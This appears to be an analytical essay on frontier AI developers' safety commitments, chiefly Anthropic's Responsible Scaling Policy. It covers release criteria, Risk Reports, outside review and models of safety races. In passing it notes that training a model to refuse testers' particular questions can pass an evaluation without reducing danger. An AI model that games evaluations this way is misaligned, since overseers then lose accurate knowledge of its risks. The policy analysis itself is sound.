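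Without a criterion, r is zero, and the developer does not test because the gain is $5 million and the cost is $30 million. With the criterion, the gain in millions of dollars is 400r + 5, which exceeds 30 once r is above 6.25 percent. Even a developer that expects to break its promise nine times in ten (r = 10 percent) would run the test, because the release is worth much more than the test costs. If the test took months and the delay cost $190 million, r would have to exceed about 49 percent. The view is therefore most persuasive when the test and the delay it causes cost little compared with the value of the release.

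In the formula, r is the developer's own estimate of what it will do. A company that has privately decided to release its model whatever happens has an r of zero, so the promise gives it no reason to test, no matter how many outsiders believe the promise.

The incentive to test also depends on the burden of proof. A developer that had promised only to withhold the model if a test showed danger could skip the test and still collect the full V. Testing would risk the release, at an average cost of (1 − q)rV, which is $90 million when r is 0.9. The test and the delay bring the total cost to $120 million, against a gain of $5 million. The more seriously a developer takes such a promise, the stronger its reason not to test. METR's proposal guards against this by requiring clear procedures to ensure that evaluations happen, and Anthropic's policy did so by setting a schedule of tests.

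### Which test, and how high the bar

A criterion that requires "an evaluation" without naming one lets the developer choose the test. Suppose that r is 0.9 and that two tests take equally long and bring the same private gain. The easy test costs $5 million, and the model has a 95 percent chance of passing it. The demanding test costs $30 million, and the model has a 60 percent chance of passing it. After paying for the test, the developer expects to unlock $422.5 million with the easy test and $240 million with the demanding one.

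The developer would choose the easy test, mostly because it would be more likely to fail the demanding one. Only $25 million of the $182.5 million difference is the cost of testing, and the rest comes from the higher chance of failing. The developer would therefore still choose the easy test if a government or charity offered the demanding one free of charge.

The developer still gains by testing if the criterion requires the much more demanding test. With the delay and the private gain included again, the developer compares $275 million with $50 million, and testing is worthwhile as long as r is above 15 percent.

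Real developers have a similar choice. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes question-and-answer tests as quick to run but possibly a poor reflection of real-world risk. To test how a model acts on its own, engineers have to build realistic environments and secure infrastructure. Anthropic was considering using the quick tests to decide when to run the slower ones.

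A criterion that names a test must also specify how hard testers should try to bring out a dangerous ability. Anthropic observed that there is no clear line between trying extremely hard to do this and training the model to have the ability. Wherever a criterion draws the line, the choice will look a little arbitrary, and so will the choice of a pass mark. Anthropic had tried to specify in advance which results would indicate an intolerable risk, because clear commitments help staff resist pressure to relax the standard when a product is due. It accepted that the resulting thresholds might be crude.

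Publishing the bar early also lets the developer prepare for it. Suppose the model has a 50 percent chance of passing, and spending $40 million on safeguards would raise that to 80 percent. With r at 0.9 and V at $500 million, the improvement is worth $135 million, so the developer spends the money. But suppose the reviewers will announce the bar only after the work is done, and the developer has a 25 percent chance of having aimed at the right one. The expected gain drops to $33.75 million, which is less than the safeguards cost. The developer would need about a 30 percent chance of guessing correctly to break even.

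The same reasoning applies to building evaluations. Karnofsky imagined a company that forecasts it will have a dangerous model in a certain number of years and staffs its teams to be ready by then. A company that expected the criterion to change every few months would have less reason to start preparing.

A predictable bar also makes it easier for a developer to prepare for the test without reducing the danger. The $40 million might buy filters that stop real attackers, or it might buy training that teaches the model to refuse the testers' particular questions. Both raise q, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. A partial remedy is to publish the standard but keep the tasks secret, as in the sample promise above, where the evaluator deposits them with a government body. The developer then knows which ability is being tested but not which tasks will be used, so it has to reduce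 that ability, or block access to it, in general.

### Why credibility may fall when it matters most

Economists use the term time inconsistency for cases where a promise is worth making but later becomes worth breaking. Before training a model, a developer loses nothing immediately by promising to withhold it if it fails a test, and the promise may reassure customers, staff and governments. If the model then fails, the developer already has most of that benefit and could still collect V by releasing it. People who foresee this will discount the promise from the start. They may include the developer's own managers, who will be reluctant to fund a demanding test if they think the company will ignore the result.

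Research on other kinds of promises suggests how a developer could make its commitment to fixed criteria credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not abuse a decisive lead in AI. It defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe will be upheld, and describes two ways to make one. A state can send a costly signal, which conveys its intentions or changes its incentives, or it can make the promise difficult or impossible to break later. A developer could do something like the second by giving an outside body control over the release. Publishing a criterion is closer to the first, since breaking a public promise has worse consequences for the developer than dropping a private plan. Anthropic called its 2023 policy a public commitment that would establish clear expectations and accountability.

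How much a public promise constrains a company depends on the company's reputation. *Conditional Recall* (2025), drawing on earlier economic theory, explains that reputation works as a commitment device only when others can monitor conduct accurately and the parties are patient. For a developer, this means that outsiders must be able to tell when it has skipped or weakened a test, and that it must value future trust more than the present launch. Contracts are also limited, because they are costly to enforce and cannot specify every situation.

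Karnofsky had the most doubt about the value of the launch. He predicted in the Carnegie Endowment paper that voluntary promises would eventually fail to hold companies back when a lot of money was at stake. In the formula, r may therefore fall as V rises. Suppose r is 90 percent for a model worth $100 million and 10 percent for one worth $900 million. Then rV is $90 million in both cases, so the developer has no extra reason to test the more valuable model. If r fell to 2 percent for that model, the gain from testing would be $19.4 million, less than the $30 million cost. The most valuable models are probably also among the most capable, so the criterion would do the least to encourage testing of the models with which a mistake could do the most harm.

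A company's release rules may stay credible even for very dangerous models. Releasing such a model against its own rules may lose the company more staff and customers than cutting corners on a minor product would, and it may attract a government's attention.

A penalty for breaking the promise can restore the incentive to test even if it is too small to enforce the promise. Suppose the developer of the $900 million model, with r still at 2 percent, would have to pay a $50 million fine if it released without a pass. The fine would hardly deter it from releasing after a failure. But a pass would spare it the fine, which adds about $39 million to the expected gain from testing. That brings the total to almost $59 million, which makes the test worthwhile again. The criterion would then be a real but limited success, since the developer would learn of the danger but might release the model anyway.

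METR's own proposal similarly separated the duty to stop scaling from the duty to evaluate. METR suggested that a developer might continue scaling, despite the danger, if it judged the risks from other developers' scaling unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe, and it would still have to test rigorously for dangerous abilities.

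Neither METR nor Karnofsky claimed that voluntary criteria would be enough. METR revised its page in October 2023 after readers worried that it might seem to present such criteria as a substitute for regulation. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind its proposal, took the same position that month in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought that early policies such as Anthropic's created urgency around protective measures and made a pause more likely if those measures were late, but he did not expect every developer to make voluntary promises or oversight of them to be adequate. Karnofsky hoped that outside audits and formal standards would follow within a few years, and then regulation based on what had worked. All three saw the voluntary stage partly as preparation for regulation, since developers would learn how to run the tests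 and regulators could later hire the people who had run them.

### Committing to a delay before release

The formula treats delay only as a loss. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a case in which delaying public release does some good. A laboratory has a new AI model that is good at finding software flaws. It can release the model to everyone immediately, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders first and commit to a set number of weeks before the public, including attackers, can use it.

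The researchers represent what follows as a race. Defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backwards from a patch once the defenders have shipped one. Each round represents a week, and a better model raises the chance that a side completes its next step in that round. The laboratory moves first, knowing how both sides will respond, and chooses the delay that maximises the defenders' welfare minus what the laboratory loses by waiting.

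When attackers and defenders share the same model, upgrading it from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changes the defenders' welfare. Defenders benefit more from getting a new model first. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the laboratory's best choice is to give only defenders access for 24 rounds, or about 168 days, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release.

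These results support committing to some delay more strongly than they support any particular length. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates of the models' skills, early access for defenders was the best option in 80 to 95 percent of trials, depending on the models compared. But the estimates came from five expert personas played by GPT-5.1, which read benchmark results and judged how often each step would succeed. The best delay for Mythos Preview was about 12 weeks when the game had one vulnerability instead of two. The researchers had no public data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values, and the best delay became shorter as the cost rose.

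The laboratory in this game also counts the defenders' losses as its own. Under the penalty for delay that the researchers chose, the laboratory loses 1.2 units by waiting 24 weeks, while the defenders gain 3.48. A company that gave the defenders' gain only a third of the weight it gave its own losses would lose by waiting that long, though a shorter delay might still benefit it. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that the delay a laboratory chooses can be shorter than the one that would be best for society.

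The game does not include safety evaluation, but a planned delay would make evaluation cheaper. If a developer is already going to wait 24 weeks before public release, it can run a trial in that time without further delay, so D falls to zero. In the original $500 million example, the test would then pay once r exceeded 1.25 percent instead of 6.25 percent. Without any criterion, the test still would not pay, because it would cost $10 million and bring only $5 million in private gains. The planned delay would not reduce the cost of tests that ought to be done before defenders get access.

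Landolt and colleagues assume that the laboratory keeps to the delay it has announced. They leave competition between laboratories to future work, so their analysis does not cover a rival that launches a similar model in week ten and tempts the laboratory to release early.

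## The view that public goals and reports work better than hard promises

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back models whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR devise such promises, led the rewrite of the policy. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and argued for the change for about a year. Anthropic and Karnofsky still wanted the policy to make the company do safety work it would otherwise postpone, but they now thought reachable goals, published and openly graded, would achieve more than a threat to stop training.

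### The case against hard promises made alone

Anthropic originally required whatever safeguards would keep the risk low, whether or not it knew how to build them. This worked for ASL-3, at a cost Anthropic judged reasonable. Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) and, with more reservations, with improving the company's security.

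The levels above ASL-3 seemed to require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the thresholds for these levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without a pause, perhaps of several years, or security so strict that it would slow the company about as much. He reports that, as a result, preparing no longer felt urgent. Staff could gamble on projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He compares them to a runner, who will finish five kilometres faster by trying to beat a personal best than the world record.

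A requirement may misdirect a company's effort even when the company can meet it. Anthropic found in 2024 that testing every three months led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones, and it lengthened the interval to six months.

Karnofsky's second argument is that test results can be too ambiguous to settle how risky a model is, so somebody has to make a judgement. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests do not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that ruling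 this out took more subjective assessment than it would like.

Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities and that safeguards were on schedule, because the opposite conclusion would have required Anthropic to slow down or stop. He did not think the company had made an unreasonable call, but the pressure he describes is a weakness in the case for hard criteria. Although a developer that has to prove its model safe cannot gain by skipping the test, it can gain by treating a doubtful result as a pass, and it gains more when its promise to slow down or stop is more credible.

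Third, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet. Karnofsky thought that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause at Anthropic as an opportunity. If the evidence of danger convinced only insiders, a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals recruit and raise money. He accepted that stopping alone might someday be right, but doubted that anyone could define the circumstances in advance.

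### How version 3 works

The policy in force in early December 2026 appears to be Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The gap between what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the industry is widest for automated AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI capabilities are advancing, or are expected to advance, at double the rate it would expect without a large contribution from AI. In the second case, the doubling must plausibly come from automation, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to finance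 ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and test its models systematically for harmful tendencies. It recommends that every developer go much further and argue convincingly that even a malicious insider with full access, up to the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

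Anthropic publishes its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and public policy. One goal in the October edition is a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic may change its goals, but it says it will try not to lower them merely because it cannot meet them.

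Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, staff describe what the models can do, how they behave and how well the safeguards work. They estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide how to proceed with training and release. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk its rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

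These reports cover some models that the public cannot use. Anthropic must include any internal model that it judges could be significantly riskier than those in earlier reports, and any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an unreleased system called Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. A criterion that applied only to release would not have required Anthropic to run or publish that test.

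Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the published version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete copy within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the company openly as long as they keep its secrets.

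Karnofsky's reasons for making review compulsory only at such a high threshold were that few organisations have both the expertise and the independence, and that a company would struggle to answer an unfair reviewer without revealing confidential information. He hoped a distant obligation would still push Anthropic to practise with reviewers early.

### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the old promise. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold.

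- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

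If a rival introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. It has no obligation to wait in what may be the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. It can still choose to pause, and it added a sentence saying so in version 3.1 after readers asked for clarification.

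### Changes since version 3.1

Version 3.2, dated 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and its rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports.

The July version changed the automated-research threshold again. Anthropic would not consider it crossed if AI tools doubled the speed of research but other sources of progress ran out, so that capabilities improved no faster than before. The company wants to detect self-reinforcing progress, which it acknowledges has been hard to define.

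Other changes in July affect who can check the work. Anthropic must now disclose every redaction, at least in general terms. Different outside reviewers may cover different parts of a report, as long as someone reviews each part. Anthropic must give fully unredacted copies to at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to one.

A report may also now describe the company's position as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wanted time to be thorough without having to add last-minute developments. Mowshowitz objects that a month has become a long time in AI, and the August report describes the situation on 15 July. The delay matters little for evidence that accumulates slowly, such as a laboratory trial, but it could easily mean that a report omits a new internal model.

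### What each instrument pays for

A Roadmap leads directly to spending on evaluation only when one of its goals concerns testing. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for successful attacks. The goal covered the filters against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic had moderate confidence of meeting it by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run against its biological-weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic had to build a better test of its safeguards to meet this goal, which is what the advocates of Roadmaps hope for, although the company judged its own success.

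Other goals may demand less. Anthropic published its first Roadmap in late February and announced on 2 April that it had met the goal of launching security research projects. Because this took no more than six weeks, the work was probably well under way when the Roadmap came out. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves, so the easy goal at least led to harder ones.

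If Anthropic misses a goal, it must say so in its next Risk Report, but the policy doesn't require it to stop training or release. Karnofsky expects the pressure to come from inside the company. Staff know that the leadership has publicly backed the goal, so anyone who endangers it meets resistance, and failure shows up in performance reviews. He thinks the old policy also worked mostly through this internal pressure. He concedes that embarrassment is a weaker threat than a halt to training, but he expects more specific and realistic goals to partly make up for this.

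The invented figures from the previous section illustrate the incentive behind a Risk Report. A developer with a model worth $500 million is considering a test that costs $10 million and brings $5 million in private gains. It can run the test for its next report without delaying the release, so it would lose only $5 million. Now suppose the test has a 20 percent chance of an alarming result, and publishing that result would cost the developer $50 million in lost business. This adds $10 million to the expected cost, so the developer will run the test only if skipping it would cost more than $15 million in lost trust.

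In the same example, a release criterion provided a stronger incentive. Even at 10 percent credibility, the chance to unlock the release was worth $40 million. That incentive grows with the model's value, but the embarrassment of publishing a thin report may not.

After a bad result, a reporting requirement gives the developer less reason to misread the evidence than a release criterion does. Under a criterion with 90 percent credibility, reading a failure as a pass is worth $450 million to the developer. If the developer only has to publish the result, the same misreading saves it $50 million. Karnofsky's argument for candour is therefore sound on this point, but having less money at stake also weakens the pressure to test. The remaining pressure has to come from readers who notice when a test is missing.

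### What happens to a thin report

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February, was over 100 pages long. In one section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It gave METR additional confidential material to check the argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim.

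That was the updated version of METR's review, which anticipated changes by Anthropic. METR (2026) said in May that it would publish another review if anything in the revised report materially affected its opinion. The weak argument therefore brought public criticism and probably some rewriting, but the policy did not require Anthropic to withdraw the model. An unsupported conclusion can also still be correct. In October, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methods of a Risk Report but affirmed that the risk was low.

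A company that cares less about METR's opinion could publish ten vague pages. Karnofsky admits the policy's wording does little to prevent this. He hopes outsiders will compare companies' reports, so that one company's good report makes another's look poor. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how such pressure can work through recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this. His account is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for researchers, but he offers no figures and has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

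Readers also need enough information to compare. METR spent part of the autumn studying internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the published study. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others develop AI faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Both reasons will probably apply to more of each report as models improve.

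### The dispute over broken promises

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. People had chosen employers and taken positions on policy because they believed Anthropic would stop if it could not make its models safe. Legislators had also drawn on such frameworks, which GovAI, an AI governance research centre, describes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

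Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He acknowledged that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and he took significant personal responsibility for the change. He objected to the idea that loosening a commitment is dishonourable in itself, because that idea would make companies afraid to correct mistakes. He wanted critics to ask whether the new policy was better.

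Some critics who had discussed the policy with Anthropic employees over several years answered that nobody had told them the promise depended on what other companies did, and that Anthropic could have written that condition into the policy if it had meant it. The critics' argument is stronger, because Anthropic wrote its 2023 escape clause for a global emergency, not ordinary competition, and a right to amend a promise is different from a condition on it. Karnofsky may still be right that keeping the promise would have done more harm than good.

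He also considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke its escape clause. He leaned against this because staff would have had two conflicting plans in the meantime, and because other developers would have learned that a company can drop its commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. He thought an earlier, openly explained revision set a better example. But the revision also weakened the new system, because roadmaps work only if people expect Anthropic to take its public goals seriously, and those who felt misled by the old promise have less reason to expect that.

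### The first threshold under the new policy

Anthropic soon faced the kind of finding that had worried Karnofsky. On 10 November 2026 it told prospective investors that it had met its automated-research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company had said one day earlier that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model, while the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

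Karnofsky had believed that, under the old policy, Anthropic would have to pause or slow down if it declared that a comparable threshold had been crossed. The November announcement fits his prediction that a company will be more candid when disclosure does not force it to stop. But it is weak evidence, because a company about to sell shares to the public has legal reasons to disclose such things anyway.

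Anthropic postponed its next training run from November to January and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, although its policy probably did not require any delay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports Amodei's view that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that nobody else was close. The postponement shows that a company may delay training without having promised to, but nobody could have predicted it from the policy.

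## The view that criteria must bind every developer

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because careless rivals could have carried on. Some people conclude that no company can keep such a promise for long by itself. They argue that a developer loses customers and staff if it pays for evaluation and accepts delays while its competitors do not, so criteria will reliably raise spending on evaluation only if they bind competitors too.

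The earlier example of a $500 million model showed that an expensive delay can make a test not worth running unless the developer is fairly likely to keep its promise. Delay costs a developer more when rivals use the time to win over its customers. A rule that made rivals wait too would remove most of this extra cost. It might also make passing more valuable, because a competitor that failed would be off the market. But if developers could choose the test under that rule, each would still prefer an easy one.

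Some early backers of company policies never thought them sufficient. Amodei, whose company published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote in November 2026 that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which Mowshowitz quotes with approval. In June 2025 he had argued that legislation might become necessary because companies' incentive to be open could change as models grew more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He did not say in either statement that company policies fail unless they become law. Karnofsky and Christiano also wanted regulation, but they thought voluntary policies would do some good before it arrived.

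### A voluntary agreement with a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers that race in pairs for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions or skips them. Precautions cost money and slow the developer down. But a developer that skips them and wins may lose all its gains in a disaster, and this risk rises with the number of rounds in which it skipped them.

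In their main example, the race takes a careful developer 100 rounds, and a careless one moves 1.5 times as fast. The prize is worth 10,000 units. The two developers also share 4 units of sales in each round in proportion to their speed, and precautions cost 1 unit a round. If a developer that is careless throughout has a 60 percent chance of disaster, their formulas give these average payoffs per round:

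| This developer | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 51 | 0.6 |
| Careless | 61 | 31 |

Each developer does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. But if both are careless, each gets 31 instead of the 51 it would get if both were careful. This conflict arises when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, caution prevails without intervention. Below it, both developers do better by being careless, because the danger is too small to justify the cost and the lost speed.

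Han and colleagues then let the developers sign an agreement before the race. It takes effect only if both sign. A developer that refuses can be careless without punishment, but the rival that wanted an agreement will then be careless too. If a developer signs and then cheats, either the other signatory or an outside institution slows it down as a penalty.

With a 60 percent chance of disaster, a developer that refuses to sign can expect 31 units a round, and one that signs and keeps its word gets 51, minus what it spends on making the agreement. One that signs and cheats gets 61 if it goes unpunished, so the penalty has to take away more than about 10 units a round to deter cheating. With a 10 percent chance of disaster, two careless developers get 69 each, and neither has a reason to sign. Han and colleagues consider this an advantage over punishing all carelessness, which would impose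 caution even where developers are better off without it. They report that voluntary agreements with penalties also produce more caution in the conflict range than punishment alone.

The outcome can depend on who imposes the penalty. In one version, an honest developer that punishes a cheat slows from 1 step a round to 0.7, while the cheat slows from 1.5 to 0.5, so the honest developer still wins. If punishing slows the honest developer by a full step instead, it stops and the cheat wins. An outside institution can impose the penalty without slowing the honest developer.

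For such an agreement to work, each developer must know whether its rival has signed and is taking the promised precautions. Nobody needs to know how large the risk is, which is useful because the dangers of AI are hard to estimate. But a developer can run a weak test and truthfully report that it found nothing, so an outsider would have to see how hard the testers tried as well as the result.

Two assumptions limit what the model can show about real companies. First, a disaster wipes out the careless developer's gains and harms nobody else, so "better off" refers only to the racers. If the model counted the public's losses, carelessness would be acceptable in fewer cases. Second, the agreement is between two developers, and a third that refuses to sign keeps its speed. Signatories can respond by dropping their precautions when competing with it, much as OpenAI's clause on rivals allows.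 Han and colleagues found similar levels of safety when the willing developers stayed careful regardless, so their result does not seem to depend on the threat to drop precautions.

### Two companies that can pause

Companies might also slow down without any agreement, if a disaster would ruin them all. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. While the more capable company's model is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

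The two simplest outcomes are that both companies race forever or that both pace themselves, advancing only as fast as the threshold. The choice between them is easy to calculate when the risk above the threshold is constant. Let k be the growth in each company's profit when both go at full speed, g the speed of the threshold as a share of full speed, r the rate at which the companies discount future profits, and λ the yearly risk of disaster. For every dollar of current yearly profit, starting level with the threshold, each company's future is worth

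1 / (r − gk) if both pace, and 1 / (r − k + λ) if both race.

Racing is therefore worth more when λ is below (1 − g)k.

In an invented example, each company earns $1 billion a year, profits grow by 10 percent a year at full speed, safety advances half as fast, and the companies discount the future at 20 percent. Pacing is then worth $6.7 billion to each company. Racing is worth $8.3 billion if the risk of disaster is 2 percent a year, the same as pacing if it is 5 percent, and only $5.6 billion if it is 8 percent.

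Above that level of risk, the companies can restrain each other. If one speeds up, the other sees it and follows at once, so the first gains no lead and both end up racing, which is worse for them than pacing. But they can also get stuck in a race. If a company's rival will race regardless, pausing when the two are tied cannot reduce the danger, because the rival's model creates it anyway. Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual racing stops being stable only at a still higher risk, where a company already ahead would rather wait than extend its lead. Between the two levels, either outcome is possible, and what each company expects of the other may decide which occurs. A shared criterion could be especially valuable there, because both companies would know when to slow down.

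The restraint depends on each company being able to see how capable the other's models are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when internal capabilities stay hidden until deployment. The longer they stay hidden, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival reacts. A criterion that applies only at release would leave that delay in place. Both companies must also agree on where the safety threshold is, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that they do.

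Fudenberg and Koh's results weaken the case that only a law can work, because rivals may restrain each other if they fear the same disaster. But they do so out of self-interest, so at a risk of 4 percent a year, the companies in the example would race even if the disaster also harmed the public a hundred times as much as it harmed them. The model also supports delay more than evaluation, because it assumes that safety improves at a fixed rate regardless of what the companies spend. A company that holds back therefore has more time to test its models but no added reason to do so.

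### An experiment with people in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put pairs of people in a race and asked them to choose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in every round. Safe moved a participant forward one step. Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

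The treatments differed only in the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent. The actual risk was proportional to the share of Unsafe choices. A participant in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30 percent risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for patterns they had not planned to test, in analyses they describe as exploratory. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

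The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their opponents. In the fullest version of the analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds that the participant would choose Unsafe in the next round by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent. Leaving out each participant's first choice barely changed the result.

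The finding in the title has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the researchers left out the first choice (p = 0.113). A lead did not seem to have this effect among participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. Winners also tended to have chosen Unsafe more often than losers, as one would expect when Unsafe moves are faster.

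If developers imitate each other, a rule that stops one from cutting corners might also keep its rivals from following. But Fernández Domingos and Han held competition constant, so their data cannot show how much less often people would choose Unsafe without a rival, and their experiment does not fully support their advice to reduce competitive pressure. Participants also could not buy an evaluation or sign an agreement, and a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk. The experiment is therefore some evidence of how carelessness spreads, but little evidence of what companies with boards, lawyers and published policies would do.

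### Proposals from the autumn of 2026

The leading American developers have put forward three plans for common criteria. In the essay he published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation on frontier AI:

1. Companies must assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and must disclose serious incidents.
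2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, must test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, following a defined procedure.
3. Independent evaluators must have roughly the same access as employees, so that they can check whether safety practices work as described.
4. Companies must wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones.
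5. A qualified agency sets capability thresholds and blocks the training or deployment of models that reach one without matching improvements in safety and security.

Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and that a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, he modelled the embedded evaluators on bank supervision and suggested that the AI testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could set the thresholds.

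Of the principles, mandatory testing by licensed outsiders would most directly oblige developers to spend on evaluation, and it would prevent a company from choosing its own easy test. Risk assessments before training and internal use would extend evaluation to stages other than release. The waiting period would leave time for a test, as a planned delay before release would, but would not require one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which Amodei says gives human researchers time to study a new model.

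Mowshowitz doubts that the first two principles would accomplish much unless lawmakers specify them well. He notes that the major companies already test before release, so a duty to test adds little if the tests have no consequences. He also can't see how to define a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily manipulate. Anthropic has written one framework to satisfy a California law and kept a separate one for its own use. If a legally required framework commits a company to less than it already does, requiring one from every company may raise spending only at the least careful companies.

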